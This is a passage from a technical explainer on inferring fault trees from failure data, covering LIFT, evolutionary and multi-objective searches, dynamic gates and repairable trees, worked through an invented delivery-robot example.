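4. Score each gate by how strongly its output is associated with the event, and add the best one.
5. Repeat until no gate is good enough or no columns are left.

In their version, a gate has at most three inputs, each column appears only once in the tree, and a new gate must score at least as high as the top gate. They score gates with the phi coefficient, a correlation measure they also used to rate the finished heater trees.

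With these rules, LIFT would learn the tree from the robot's table in two rounds. In the first, only "P OR N" matches the top event in every row and scores 1. In the second, "C AND L" scores 1 for N, while "C OR L" scores 0.25. The result is the design-time tree, now with N as a named intermediate event.

Without the column for N, the algorithm learns a tree that omits the planner, the robot's only single point of failure. The best gate for the top event is then "C AND L", which scores 0.88 because it explains 18 of the 23 failures. "P OR L" is next with 0.47. After the algorithm chooses "C AND L", only the planner's column is left. A gate needs two inputs, so the algorithm cannot add another gate.

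### The Mantel-Haenszel test, worked on the robot

The original LIFT scored gates with a test that Mantel and Haenszel published in 1959 for studies of disease. Medical researchers often need to know whether an exposure is linked to an illness among people who are alike in other ways, such as age. The test divides the records into groups, or strata, within which the other factor is constant. It checks for a link within each stratum and pools the results.

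For the robot, one can ask whether camera misses are linked to the top event once lidar misses are held fixed. That makes two strata, the 100 encounters in which the lidar missed the obstacle and the 9,900 in which it did not. Suppose a stratum has n encounters, of which m are camera misses and f are failures. If camera misses and failures were unrelated within the stratum, the expected number of encounters with both would be

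e = m × f / n

and this number would vary by chance with variance

v = m × (n − m) × f × (n − f) / (n² × (n − 1)).

| | Lidar misses | Lidar works |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters (n) | 100 | 9,900 |
| Camera misses (m) | 18 | 182 |
| Failures (f) | 18 | 5 |
| Camera miss and failure, observed (a) | 18 | 0 |
| Camera miss and failure, expected (e) | 3.24 | 0.09 |
| Variance (v) | 2.20 | 0.09 |

The test statistic adds up the differences between observed and expected counts over the strata, subtracts one half as a correction for using whole-number counts, squares the result and divides it by the total variance:

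MH = (|Σ(a − e)| − 0.5)² / Σv = (14.67 − 0.5)² / 2.29 ≈ 88

If there were no link in either stratum, the statistic would exceed 3.84 by chance in only about one table in twenty. A value of 88 leaves no reasonable doubt that camera misses matter even after allowing for lidar misses.

An AND gate and an OR gate both produce a strong link between the camera and the top event, so the statistic of 88 doesn't show that the gate is an AND. Suppose the robot had an OR gate and failed whenever either sensor missed. All 100 encounters with a lidar miss would end in failure, so that stratum would provide no information about the camera. In the other stratum, all 182 camera misses would end in failure, and the statistic would be about 9,600.

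The evidence for an AND gate is visible in the separate strata but hidden when they are pooled into a single number. When the lidar misses, all 18 camera misses end in failure, and none of the other 82 encounters do. When the lidar works, none of the 182 camera misses end in failure, and the five failures in that stratum all come from the planner. A camera miss therefore leads to failure only when the lidar also misses, as an AND gate requires.

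LIFT can recover it by scoring whole gates. If the output of "C AND L" is added as a column and the planner is held fixed, the statistic for its link with the top event is about 9,400, compared with about 590 for "C OR L". Both are far above 3.84, so the threshold alone would accept either gate, and the algorithm has to compare the scores.

The result also depends on which variable is held fixed. When N is held fixed, the link between camera misses and the top event disappears. In the 18 encounters with N, the camera always missed and the robot always failed, so there is nothing to compare, and in the remaining encounters no camera miss led to failure. This is useful for placing the camera below N rather than directly under the top event, but an analyst who held N fixed by mistake would conclude that the camera was irrelevant.

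A statistic may also be large just because the table contains many records. With ten times as many encounters in the same proportions, the robot's statistic of 88 would grow to about 940, even though the sensors had not changed. In millions of field records, even a trivial association would pass the 3.84 threshold. Verkuil and colleagues replaced the test with the phi coefficient because phi stays the same when the data set grows. However, they use phi without strata, so it does not hold any other variables fixed.

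### Accuracy, noise and running time

Nauta and colleagues tested LIFT on synthetic cases and examined how its performance varied with data quality. Linard and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on LIFT, later compared LIFT with other methods while testing their own evolutionary algorithm. They generated 100 random fault trees, each with 6 to 15 basic events, and a data set of 200 to 230,000 records for each tree. They trained each method on about two thirds of all possible combinations of events and scored it on all of them.

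LIFT was less accurate than the leading methods. The two most accurate were C4.5, the decision-tree learner used for the heater cut-offs, and a support vector machine, a classifier that predicts the top event without producing a fault tree, though C4.5 was slow. Linard and colleagues attribute LIFT's weaker results to its running time and its need for data on intermediate events.

These conditions were favorable to every method. For a tree with 15 basic events, two thirds of all combinations is nearly 22,000, and in most of them six or more components fail together. A fleet of robots would encounter only a tiny fraction of these combinations. The ranking is therefore better evidence of how well the methods reconstruct logic from rich data than of how well they would work on a field log.

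To test the effect of noise, Linard and colleagues corrupted up to 5 per cent of the records by changing at least one value in each. Noise always reduced the accuracy of the learned trees, but their evolutionary algorithm was relatively robust compared with the other methods. They say LIFT can tolerate a small amount of noise.

The error rate that counts as small depends on how rare the failures are. Suppose 1 per cent of the robot's 9,713 uneventful rows each had one wrong entry, spread evenly over the three basic events and the top event. About 24 of these rows would wrongly record a late planner, compared with only five genuine cases. The robot would have stopped normally in most of the rows that record a late planner. A decision tree labels each leaf with its majority outcome, so it would no longer find the rule {P}.

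Running time limits LIFT more severely, because in the worst case it grows exponentially with the number of events in the data. The heater table has 27 sensor columns, which form 3,276 groups of two or three. Each group can be joined by AND or OR, so there are 6,552 candidates for the top gate. If gates could have any number of inputs, there would be more than 268 million. Capping gates at three inputs let Verkuil and colleagues build a tree in a few tens of seconds on a desktop computer after setting the cut-offs.

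Other methods besides LIFT had this problem. Linard and colleagues also used seven published fault trees with 6 to 14 basic events and generated 10 million records for each so that rare failures would appear often enough. Some runs in that comparison produced no result within a week.

### What a greedy search can miss

LIFT is a greedy algorithm that adds the best gate available at each step and, unlike a search over whole trees, cannot revise an earlier choice. Verkuil and colleagues point out that the finished tree may therefore not have the best average score, and that other structures may be just as good.

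The rule that each column appears only once gives early choices greater consequences. Suppose a low battery could disable both of the invented robot's sensors. The correct tree would include the battery under both the camera and the lidar, making it a single point of failure. Under the rule, the battery could appear only under whichever sensor received its gate first. The learned tree would then show a low battery as dangerous only when something else also disabled the other sensor. Verkuil and colleagues adopted the rule to save computing time and expect that lifting it could only improve the trees.

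Because a gate needs at least two inputs, the algorithm can also add events that don't belong. In one tree for the heater's supply-water warning, it included a room thermostat setting that never crossed its cut-off. Verkuil and colleagues advise ignoring this setting because it was there only to complete a gate.

Choosing the best of thousands of candidates can also produce false positives. If none of the 6,552 candidate gates had any real link to the top event, around 330 would still exceed 3.84 by chance on average, and a greedy search would pick the most extreme. An analyst can raise the threshold or check the chosen gate on records the algorithm has not used, but with only 23 failures, the robot's engineers have few to set aside for that check.

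Later gates only have to match the top gate's score, so a weak top gate allows weak gates below it. This may be why the heater trees were deep only when their scores were low. The best tree for a missing flame signal scored 0.30 and included 20 of the 27 sensor variables, so an engineer would struggle to act on it.

### Confounders that nobody logged

A confounder is a condition that influences two events and so makes them look linked even if neither affects the other. Fog is a confounder for the invented robot's camera and lidar misses. In 10,000 encounters, the camera and the lidar both missed the obstacle 18 times, but only two joint misses would be expected if their misses were independent. Without stratification, the Mantel-Haenszel statistic for this link is about 124. An algorithm looking for causes of lidar misses might well put camera misses below them in the tree.

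Dividing the records by weather removes the link. In the 500 foggy encounters, the camera missed 120 obstacles and the lidar missed 75. If the sensors failed independently, the expected number of joint misses would be 120 × 75 / 500 = 18, which matches the number observed. In clear weather, 0.2 joint misses are expected and none were observed. The pooled statistic falls to nearly zero. Fog makes each sensor worse, and in these records it accounts for all of the apparent link between their misses.

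Without the weather column, the test would have returned 124 with no sign of an error. The same is true of any condition without a column, such as dirt on a cover that both sensors share or a particular kind of dark, glossy obstacle.

Logging every conceivable condition would not solve the problem either, because stratifying on all of them would make the strata too small. A stratum without a failure has zero variance and contributes nothing to a test of the top event. The robot failed 23 times, so at most 23 strata can contribute. The engineers therefore have to decide in advance which few conditions to hold fixed, and that decision relies on the expert judgement that learning from data was supposed to reduce.

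The test is also symmetric. Swapping camera misses and failures in the table gives the same 88, so determining the direction of the link requires other information. For the heaters, Verkuil and colleagues used knowledge of the plumbing to argue that low supply-water temperature probably causes low return-water temperature, because the water passes through the supply side first.

Researchers disagree about how far LIFT's trees can be read as causal. In 2019, Linard and colleagues counted LIFT among the few automated methods that validate causality. In 2022, Verkuil and colleagues wrote more cautiously that their trees capture correlations, since causes are hard to extract from data collected without intervening. Their version had dropped the stratified test, which explains part of the difference. But even with the test, "validate" is too strong unless the table includes the important confounders.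 The robot's engineers could get better evidence from a trial with soft obstacles, covering the camera for some randomly chosen encounters, the lidar for others and both for a few more. Fog and dirt would then be equally likely in every group, whether or not anyone had recorded them.

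## Learning the tree by evolutionary search

LIFT builds a tree one gate at a time and cannot undo an early mistake. An evolutionary algorithm instead keeps a population of whole trees, changes them at random and retains the ones that fit the data best. Linard and colleagues designed the first such algorithm for fault trees in 2019. It needs data columns for the basic events and the top event, but not for intermediate events.

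Random search makes sense because the number of possibilities grows rapidly with the number of basic events. With three basic events, as in the invented robot, there are only 18 coherent structure functions, excluding systems that always or never fail, so a program could try them all. With eight there are more than 10²², and many different trees can represent each one.

### Mutation, crossover and selection

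The search starts from two trees. One joins all the basic events under a single AND gate, and the other joins them under a single OR gate. Seven operators then produce new trees:

| Operator | What it changes | Example with the robot's events |
|---|---|---|
| Create a gate | moves some inputs of a gate under a new AND or OR gate | P OR C OR L becomes P OR (C AND L) |
| Change a gate | turns AND into OR, or OR into AND | P OR (C AND L) becomes P OR (C OR L) |
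| Delete a gate | removes a gate other than the top one | P OR (C AND L) loses its AND gate |
| Disconnect an event | takes a basic event out of the tree | P OR C OR L becomes P OR C |
| Connect an event | puts a missing basic event under a random gate | P OR C becomes P OR C OR L |
| Move an event | shifts a basic event to a different gate | P OR (C AND L) becomes P AND C AND L |
| Crossover | swaps randomly chosen branches of two trees | P OR (C OR L) and C AND (P AND L) become P OR (P AND L) and C AND (C OR L) |

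Crossover is the only operator that can put the same event under two gates, which lets the search represent a low battery that disables both of the robot's sensors. The heater version of LIFT could not represent this.

The algorithm scores each new tree by its accuracy, the share of records for which it predicts the top event correctly. It then keeps the highest-scoring trees, old or new, and repeats. It stops when a tree reaches 100 per cent accuracy, when the best tree has not improved for a set number of rounds, or after a maximum number of rounds. Linard and colleagues compared this strict selection with four less strict schemes, such as choosing trees at random or in small tournaments. Strict selection gave the most accurate trees and reached them fastest.

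For the invented robot, the OR tree wrongly predicts a failure in 264 of the 10,000 encounters, because most single sensor misses are harmless. The search can correct this in one change if the first operator happens to move the camera and the lidar under a new AND gate. This produces the design-time tree, which predicts every encounter correctly.

However, the two starting trees show a weakness of accuracy as a measure. The AND tree predicts a failure only if all three events occur together, which never happened, so it misses all 23 failures but still has an accuracy of 99.77 per cent. The OR tree catches every failure, but its accuracy is only 97.36 per cent because of its false alarms.

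### Tests on synthetic and industrial data

Linard and colleagues ran the search with 100 trees for at most 100 rounds. On the 100 random fault trees they also used to test LIFT, the search was reasonably accurate and fast, but a perfect tree became harder to find as the number of basic events grew. On the seven published trees, the search was always among the most accurate methods and either the fastest or the second fastest.

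They also counted which operators produced trees that survived into the next round. Creating gates and disconnecting events worked well in the early rounds. Changing a gate's type rarely helped, probably because a change near the top of a tree alters most of its predictions.

The industrial data were 9,000 records from a machine that logs when its nozzles fail. Eight possible contributing factors served as basic events. The best tree from ten runs had an accuracy of 0.997, and domain experts validated it. The experts' approval is better evidence than the accuracy, because a tree can reach 0.997 without predicting any failures if failures are rare enough, as the robot's AND tree shows.

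### Why accuracy alone produces large, unstable trees

Suppose the search has found the robot's correct tree, and a random change adds the branch "P AND C" under the top OR gate. The new branch makes no difference, since P alone already causes the failure. Both trees are 100 per cent accurate, so a search that scores trees only on accuracy does not favour the smaller one. In a search that has not yet reached a perfect score, such branches can accumulate round after round and slow the search down, because larger trees take longer to evaluate.

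Which of the equally accurate trees survives is random, so two runs on the same data can return trees that look quite different. Linard and colleagues acknowledged both problems and addressed them by rewriting the best tree at the end of a run in a standard form, an AND of ORs. They decided against simplifying every tree in every round because this would leave fewer mutations to try. They suggested adding tree size as a second selection criterion in future work.

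### Size, prediction error and cut sets together

Jimenez-Roa and colleagues followed this suggestion in 2022 with FT-MOEA, short for fault trees via multi-objective evolutionary algorithms. It uses the same seven operators and the same two starting trees, but it minimises three quantities at once:

- **Size** is the number of gates plus the number of leaves. An event that appears twice counts twice.
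- **Prediction error** is one minus the accuracy.
- **Cut-set mismatch** measures how far the tree's minimal cut sets differ from those in the data.

To calculate the mismatch, the algorithm first has to read the minimal cut sets off the failure record table. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues use a procedure that Lazarova-Molnar, Niloofar and Barta published in 2020:

1. List every combination of basic events that occurred with the top event.
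2. Save the combination with the fewest events as a minimal cut set.
3. Delete it from the list, along with any other combination that contains it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

The robot's table has two failure patterns, {P} and {C, L}. The procedure saves {P} first, finds no other pattern containing P to delete, and then saves {C, L}. A table with all eight combinations would have five failure patterns. Saving {P} would delete {P, C}, {P, L} and {P, C, L}, so the procedure would still end with {P} and {C, L}.

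The procedure does not use the number of encounters that support a pattern. If one faulty row recorded a failure with only a camera miss, the procedure would save {C} and then delete {C, L}, even though 18 encounters support the latter. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues therefore advise using cut sets only when the data contain no errors.

The mismatch compares the cut sets from the data, D, with those of a candidate tree, F:

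mismatch = 1 − S(D, F) / √(S(D, D) × S(F, F))

S(X, Y) is the sum, over every pairing of a cut set from X with one from Y, of the squared number of events they share. The fraction is the RV coefficient, a generalisation of the squared correlation. The starting tree P OR C OR L has the cut sets {P}, {C} and {L}, and the data has {P} and {C, L}. Three pairings between the tree's cut sets and the data's share one event each and the others share none, so S(D, F) = 3. Within the data, S(D, D) = 1² + 2² = 5, and within the tree, S(F, F) = 3. The mismatch is 1 − 3/√15, or about 0.23.

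| Candidate tree | Size | Prediction error | Cut-set mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| P alone | 2 | 0.0018 | 0.55 |
| C AND L | 3 | 0.0005 | 0.11 |
| P AND C AND L | 4 | 0.0023 | 0.25 |
| P OR C OR L | 4 | 0.0264 | 0.23 |
| P OR (C AND L) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| (P OR C) AND (P OR L) | 7 | 0 | 0 |

No tree in the table is best on all three measures, so the algorithm compares them by dominance. One tree dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. "C AND L" dominates both starting trees because it is smaller and fits the data better on both other measures. The five-node tree dominates the seven-node tree because it is smaller and equally accurate. No candidate dominates "P alone", "C AND L" or "P OR (C AND L)", so these three form the first Pareto front. The second front contains the trees dominated only by members of the first, and so on.

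FT-MOEA fills the next generation one front at a time. If a front has more trees than there are places left, the algorithm favours those whose measures differ most from their neighbours', which keeps the population varied. At the end, it picks a tree with small errors and a small size from the first front, which for the robot would be the design-time tree.

### The propulsion experiment

Jimenez-Roa and colleagues tested FT-MOEA on six published fault trees. One of them, from a NASA handbook, describes a small spacecraft's propulsion system. It has 23 nodes and eight basic events, some of which appear more than once. They generated 250,000 rows from this tree, covering every possible combination of events, and ran the search with 400 trees per generation.

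FT-MOEA found a tree with no prediction error and no cut-set mismatch in the 20th generation, after about 20 minutes. The tree had only 14 nodes but the same logic as the original. When Jimenez-Roa and colleagues minimised prediction error alone, as in the 2019 algorithm, the error fell faster at first but stopped falling from about the tenth generation, while the trees grew to as many as 100 nodes. This search took about four hours and never found a perfect tree.

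The contrast is smaller over repeated runs. *Reliability and Maintenance for Engineering Systems*, Jimenez Roa's dissertation (2025), gives results for five runs of each algorithm. On the propulsion system, the accuracy-only search took a median of 47 minutes and FT-MOEA took 30. The median tree had 24 nodes with the accuracy-only search and 20 with FT-MOEA, so the 14-node tree was smaller than FT-MOEA's usual result. In most runs, the accuracy-only search also found all seven minimal cut sets. Minimising three quantities helped mainly by making the result more consistent.

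The advantage was clearer when the data contained irrelevant events. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues added as many as six columns for events that had no effect on the propulsion system. FT-MOEA always returned a tree with the correct number of basic events, while the accuracy-only search did worse as more of these columns were added. Field logs are likely to contain many such columns.

However, when the search favoured small trees, it sometimes returned one that made a few wrong predictions. Across the six systems, the only version that always found an exact tree minimised prediction error and cut-set mismatch but ignored size.

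Comparing cut sets is also slow for large trees, because the algorithm must first rewrite each tree as an OR of ANDs. When Jimenez-Roa and colleagues started the search from a 98-node tree, the first three generations took about three days.

### SymLearn: splitting the problem

Jimenez-Roa, Volk and Stoelinga (2022), in *Data-Driven Inference of Fault Tree Models Exploiting Symmetry and Modularisation*, sped up the search by splitting it into smaller problems. Their program, SymLearn, first extracts the minimal cut sets from the data and groups them into modules that share no basic events. It then looks for symmetries, which are events or groups of events that can be swapped without changing the conditions under which the system fails. FT-MOEA learns a tree for one module, and SymLearn copies that tree for any symmetric module and renames the events. Finally, SymLearn joins the modules' trees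 under an OR gate.

Suppose the invented robot also had a camera and a lidar at the back for reversing. The cut sets would then include {C, L} for the front and a matching pair for the back. These pairs share no events, so SymLearn would learn the AND gate once and copy it. Such a symmetry concerns only the logic, so the camera and the lidar are interchangeable in the robot's records even though the camera misses twice as many obstacles.

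Jimenez-Roa and colleagues tested SymLearn mainly on simulated truss bridges, whose bars form symmetric patterns. When the cut sets split into independent modules, SymLearn finished within two minutes, while FT-MOEA alone took at least an hour. However, its trees can be larger because an event shared by two symmetric parts appears in both. The method also works only if the top gate is an OR, since an AND at the top would mix events from different branches in the same cut set.

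### FT-MOEA-CM: more ways to measure error

In *Fault Tree inference using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms and Confusion Matrix-based metrics*, Jimenez-Roa, Rusnac and colleagues (2024) replaced the slow cut-set comparison with metrics based on the four possible outcomes of a prediction: a correctly predicted failure, a correctly predicted success, a false alarm and a missed failure. The counts of these outcomes form a confusion matrix, hence the "CM" in the method's name, FT-MOEA-CM.

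They considered 17 measures, 16 from the confusion matrix and one for tree size. Many of them rise and fall together, so using all of them adds little. Principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the independent patterns of variation in a set of measures, reduced the 17 to seven. The table shows these seven measures for a poor candidate tree for the robot, which predicts a failure whenever the lidar misses the obstacle. This tree correctly predicts 18 failures and 9,895 successes, but raises 82 false alarms and misses five failures.

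| Measure | Meaning | Value for "L alone" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all predictions that are correct | 0.991 |
| Specificity | share of actual successes that the tree predicts | 0.992 |
| Negative predictive value | share of predicted successes that are real | 0.9995 |
| Precision | share of predicted failures that are real | 0.18 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | correlation between prediction and outcome | 0.37 |
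| Diagnostic odds ratio | product of the two correct counts divided by product of the two wrong counts | 434 |
| Size | gates plus leaves | 2 |

This tree looks nearly perfect on accuracy alone, but its precision and Matthews coefficient show that it isn't. The Matthews coefficient is the same as the phi coefficient, which replaced the Mantel-Haenszel test in the heater study.

Safety engineers would probably care most about sensitivity, the share of actual failures that a tree predicts, but it is not among the seven measures. The analysis selected measures that varied independently across six test systems, a criterion that does not account for how serious each kind of error is. A search for rare failures might need different measures.

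With either all 17 measures or the best seven, FT-MOEA-CM found an exact tree for all six systems, whereas FT-MOEA failed on two. The new program also uses several processor cores at once and stores the scores of trees it has already evaluated. It was not always faster, as these median times in minutes from the dissertation's five-run comparison show:

| System | Basic events | Accuracy only | FT-MOEA | SymLearn | FT-MOEA-CM |
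|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft propulsion | 8 | 46.6 | 29.9 | – | 16.9 |
| Ship mooring | 13 | 0.1 | 218.8 | – | 216.4 |
| Tree written by GPT-4 | 15 | – | 254.2 | – | 402.8 |
| Truss bridge 1 | 10 | – | 214.7 | 211.9 | 47.9 |
| Truss bridge 2 | 24 | – | 112.2 | 0.7 | – |
| Truss bridge 3 | 20 | – | 91.4 | 2.2 | – |

The accuracy-only search did well on the mooring system because every search starts from an OR tree, which is already correct for a system where any one of the 13 basic events causes a failure. The accuracy-only search stops as soon as it has a perfect score, while the other two keep looking for a smaller tree until 20 generations pass without improvement or they reach their limit. SymLearn gained almost nothing on the first bridge, which has symmetries but no independent modules.

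All these tests used small trees and error-free tables that contained every combination of basic events. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues generated their data this way because real failure data are scarce. A fleet's logs would contain only a small fraction of the combinations.

### Same logic, different shape

Even a complete and error-free table cannot distinguish between the last two candidates for the robot, "P OR (C AND L)" and "(P OR C) AND (P OR L)", because they give the same output for all eight combinations of events. More records of the planner, camera, lidar and top event would not help.

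An engineer would nevertheless learn different things about the robot from the two trees. In the first, the intermediate event is "both sensors miss the obstacle", which corresponds to the robot's obstacle detection. In the second, the intermediate events are "the planner is late or the camera misses" and "the planner is late or the lidar misses", neither of which corresponds to a part of the robot. The 2019 algorithm would return the second tree, because its standard form is an AND of ORs.

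Choosing the smallest tree avoids this for the robot, but the smallest tree does not always match how designers built the system. The published mooring tree has 25 nodes, including eight OR gates that group the basic events into subsystems. An OR of ORs has the same logic as one large OR, so the learned tree has a single gate and 14 nodes. It predicts every failure correctly but contains none of the subsystems.

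One branch of the 14-node propulsion tree had the same intermediate events as the original, while the other had new ones created by the algorithm. The tree for another of the six systems, which models the risk of catching COVID-19 on a construction site, shrank from 33 nodes to 13. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues then had to work out what its new intermediate events might mean, and labelled one of them "transmissibility". This label is an interpretation, because the data contain no record of that event.

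The tree's shape doesn't affect the minimal cut sets, or the probability of the top event if analysts calculate it correctly. The shape matters when engineers want to know which subsystem failed, assign that subsystem to a team or add a monitor to it. They then need information that isn't in the basic-event columns. One source is a logged intermediate event, such as the robot's "no detection reaches the planner". LIFT requires intermediate events to be logged.

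The search can also start from a partial tree drawn by experts. Linard and colleagues tested a version of their algorithm that keeps this skeleton fixed and changes only the parts below it. Given the top two layers, it learned trees with an accuracy above 95 per cent and ran up to ten times faster than the search without a skeleton. Because they took the skeletons from the true trees, they did not test what happens if the experts are wrong.

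Recent work with real fleet data relies on experts for the tree's whole structure. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Stochastic Fault Trees for Proactive Maintenance of Railway Vehicles*, Carnevali, Fantechi and colleagues (2026) studied the traction control units of regional trains run by the Italian operator Trenord. They took the gates from system schematics and safety documents, and used diagnostic logs and repair records only to estimate how long faults take to appear and lead to failures. This gives every intermediate event a known meaning, but engineers still have to build the tree and decide which alarms belong to which failure.

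## Learning from the order and timing of events

LIFT and the evolutionary algorithms learn from tables in which each row records whether each event occurred. A row shows which events occurred together, but not which came first, how long each lasted or whether a component recovered. Often this missing information isn't needed. For example, if the hypothetical robot's camera and lidar both miss an obstacle, the robot fails to stop regardless of which missed it first. But order matters when one component is on standby to replace another.

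Suppose the invented robot also had a backup planner, and a monitor that switches to it when the main planner freezes. If the monitor fails first and the planner then freezes, nothing starts the backup, and the robot does not brake. If the planner freezes first, the monitor has already switched to the backup by the time it fails, and the robot carries on safely. Suppose both events occurred in 40 trips, and the monitor failed first in 12 of them. The failure record table would have 40 rows with "yes" for both events, of which 12 end in failure and 28 do not. No tree of AND and OR gates over these two events can fit all 40 rows.

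In *Reliability Analysis of Dynamic Systems by Translating Temporal Fault Trees*, Kabir, Walker and Papadopoulos describe a general limit of classical fault trees, which can represent combinations of faults but not sequences.

### Gates for order and standby

Dynamic fault trees add gates that depend on time:

| Gate | What it expresses | Example in the extended robot |
|---|---|---|
| Priority-AND | failure only if all inputs fail in a set order | the monitor fails, then the main planner freezes |
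| Priority-OR | failure only if the first input fails before any of the others | the planner freezes before a flat battery halts the robot |
| Spare | failure once the main part and all its spares have failed | both planners freeze |
| Functional dependency | one event makes other components fail at once | a blown fuse disables the camera and the lidar |
| Sequence | certain orders are impossible | the backup planner cannot freeze before it has started |

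Priority gates and sequence gates are easy to confuse. *One Net Fits All* (2018) explains that a priority gate allows events to happen in any order but passes on a failure only if they happen in the required order. A sequence gate does not allow any other order in the model.

*Formal Probabilistic Analysis of Dynamic Fault Trees in HOL4* (2018) defines three kinds of spare by how they can fail while waiting. A cold spare cannot fail until it is switched on. A hot spare is as likely to fail while waiting as while working, and a warm spare can fail in either state, but with different probabilities.

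The difference affects the calculated risk. Suppose each of the robot's planners freezes at a constant rate λ, the switch always works and nobody repairs anything during a period t. If λt = 0.1, the probability of losing both planners is

- hot spare: (1 − e^−0.1)² ≈ 0.0091
- cold spare: 1 − e^−0.1 × (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.0047

An ordinary AND gate gives the first figure, which is correct for a hot spare but overstates the risk for a cold one by nearly a factor of two. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) argues that the analysis of future vehicle guidance systems needs dynamic fault trees, because these systems must keep operating after a failure and ordinary trees cannot faithfully model their cold spares and complex dependencies.

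### From component histories to a repairable tree

Timestamps are useful even without dynamic gates. Lazarova-Molnar, Niloofar and Barta (2020), in *Data-Driven Fault Tree Modeling for Reliability Assessment of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use them to learn repairable fault trees, in which components can fail and recover many times. Their input is a history for each component and for the whole system, which lists failure and repair times in turn. One component in their example fails at time 4.59 and works again at 5.05. The method has five steps:

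1. Merge the histories into one table, with a new row whenever something changes state.
2. Find the minimal cut sets from the rows in which the system is down.
3. Join the cut sets with an OR gate and simplify the result with Boolean algebra.
4. Fit probability distributions to each component's times to failure and times to repair.
5. Simulate the tree to find how often the system is down.

In their five-component example, the true tree has six minimal cut sets of three components each. The algebra reduces them to "(1 or 2) and at least two of 3, 4 and 5". The condition on 3, 4 and 5 is a voting gate, which fails when a given number of its inputs have failed.

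Repairs can also show which component failures were not needed to cause the system failure. At time 8.43 in the example, components 1, 2, 3 and 4 are down, and so is the system. Component 1 recovers at 8.77, but the system stays down until component 3 recovers at 8.89, so components 2, 3 and 4 are enough to cause the failure. A table with one row for the whole episode would contain only the set of all four components.

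The fourth step yields a mean time to failure (MTTF) and a mean time to repair (MTTR). In the long run, a component is out of action for this share of the time, its unavailability:

unavailability = MTTR / (MTTR + MTTF)

To follow the unavailability from moment to moment, the simulation moves forward in small steps of length Δt. It tracks every possible state, its probability and how long the component has been in it. The chance of leaving a state during the next step is

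p = Δt × f(a) / (1 − F(a))

where a is the time already spent in the state, f is the fitted probability density and F(a) is the probability that the change would have happened by then. Niloofar and Lazarova-Molnar (2023), in *Data-driven extraction and analysis of repairable fault trees from time series data*, work through a case with steps of 0.1. Failures occur at a constant rate of 0.1, so the chance of failing in any step is 0.01. Repairs follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so the chance of completing one in the first step is only 0.0055. By the same formula it rises to about 0.08 once the repair has lasted two time units.

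In the 2020 test, Lazarova-Molnar and colleagues generated 10,000 failure and repair times from a tree with eight basic events, and their method recovered every minimal cut set. The test conditions favored the method because components ran for 10 time units on average and took 2 to repair, so each was down for a sixth of the time and joint failures were common. The researchers acknowledge that rare faults require long monitoring, and recommend the method mainly for systems where faults are frequent and not catastrophic.

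"Repair" also needs a different meaning for a learned component. If the invented robot's camera misses an obstacle, the miss is "repaired" when the detector reports the obstacle. How long the miss lasts depends on fog, light and distance rather than on a technician, so a distribution fitted to such times describes the conditions of the trial as much as the camera.

### Missing records and combinations that never occurred

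Niloofar and Lazarova-Molnar (2021), in *Data-Driven Modelling of Repairable Fault Trees from Time Series Data*, extended the method to logs with missing entries. For each component, they fitted a logistic regression, a formula for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to the rows where that component's state is known. They then used the formula to fill in the component's missing states from the time and the states of the other components and the system.

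They tested this on three simulated systems, deleting 5, 15 or 40 per cent of the values at random and repeating each test 100 times. These are the results for the smallest and largest gaps:

| Simulated system | True unavailability | Estimate with 5% missing | Estimate with 40% missing | True cut sets found (5% / 40% missing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five components | 0.0216 | 0.0274 | 0.0383 | 74% / 44% |
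| System with a pair of pumps | 0.00013 | 0.016 | 0.042 | 91% / 61% |
| Railway radio control centre | 6.9 × 10⁻¹² | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 71% / 27% |

With only 5 per cent of values missing, the estimate for the railway system was about 26,000 times too high. Niloofar and Lazarova-Molnar suspect that the method did poorly because failures in this system are so rare. Cut-set extraction treats every row as correct, so one wrong entry could make either of the system's two redundant data buses look like a single point of failure. Each bus is down about a millionth of the time, more than 100,000 times the true figure for the system.

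Combinations that never occurred cause the opposite error, because the learned tree lacks the corresponding cut sets and makes the system look too safe. In their 2023 version, Niloofar and Lazarova-Molnar use a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the components as independent sources of evidence, to predict whether each unseen combination would bring the system down. Given a tenth of the data from a simulated multiprocessor computer, the original method found 11 per cent of the true cut sets and underestimated unavailability by a factor of about 20,000. With the classifier, it found 42 per cent and estimated unavailability almost exactly, presumably because a few cut sets account for nearly all the downtime. Given all the data, the original method found every cut set.

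The classifier's guesses can also remove a component that matters. In a ten-row example from the same paper, component 3 is down in every row, so there are no observations of whether the system would survive if that component worked. The original method keeps component 3 in both minimal cut sets, but the guesses remove it from both. Niloofar and Lazarova-Molnar warn that a tree based on so few combinations is probably unreliable.

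None of these three versions learns gates that depend on order. From the robot's 40 trips, they would produce a fault tree in which a failed monitor and a frozen planner together always cause a failure, because they collect cut sets only from rows where the system is down. An algorithm that learns a priority-AND would have to count the two orders separately. The system failed in all 12 trips in which the monitor failed first, and in none of the other 28.

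In 2023, Niloofar and Lazarova-Molnar also proposed a way to learn dynamic fault trees from time series, using truth tables that record the order of events. Waghen (2020) developed a multilevel, time-based fault tree that needs little expert input. *Data Driven Real Timed Failure Propagation Graph Refinement* uses data to refine a different kind of diagram, a graph of how failures spread and how their effects develop over time. Experts usually draw these graphs by hand. The method was tried on a physical testbed that emulates a spacecraft's power system.

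### Predictive Fault Trees

Process mining reconstructs how a process runs from an event log in which every entry has a time, an activity and a case number. *Inferring failure processes via causality analysis* (De Fazio, Depaire and colleagues, January 2026) applies it to failures. Each case is a complete episode, from normal operation through fault and failure to repair and recovery. The result is a Predictive Fault Tree, in which components have states such as up, standby, failing and down. Logical conditions on other components and on sensor readings replace gates.

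The running example is a train with a main engine and a standby engine. In one case, the standby engine goes down and the train enters the "failing" state a second later, but it can still run. In another, the temperature passes 70 °C at 07:34:00, both engines go down at 07:34:30 and the train goes down at 07:34:31. Without the temperature readings, the two engine failures in the second case would look like a coincidence.

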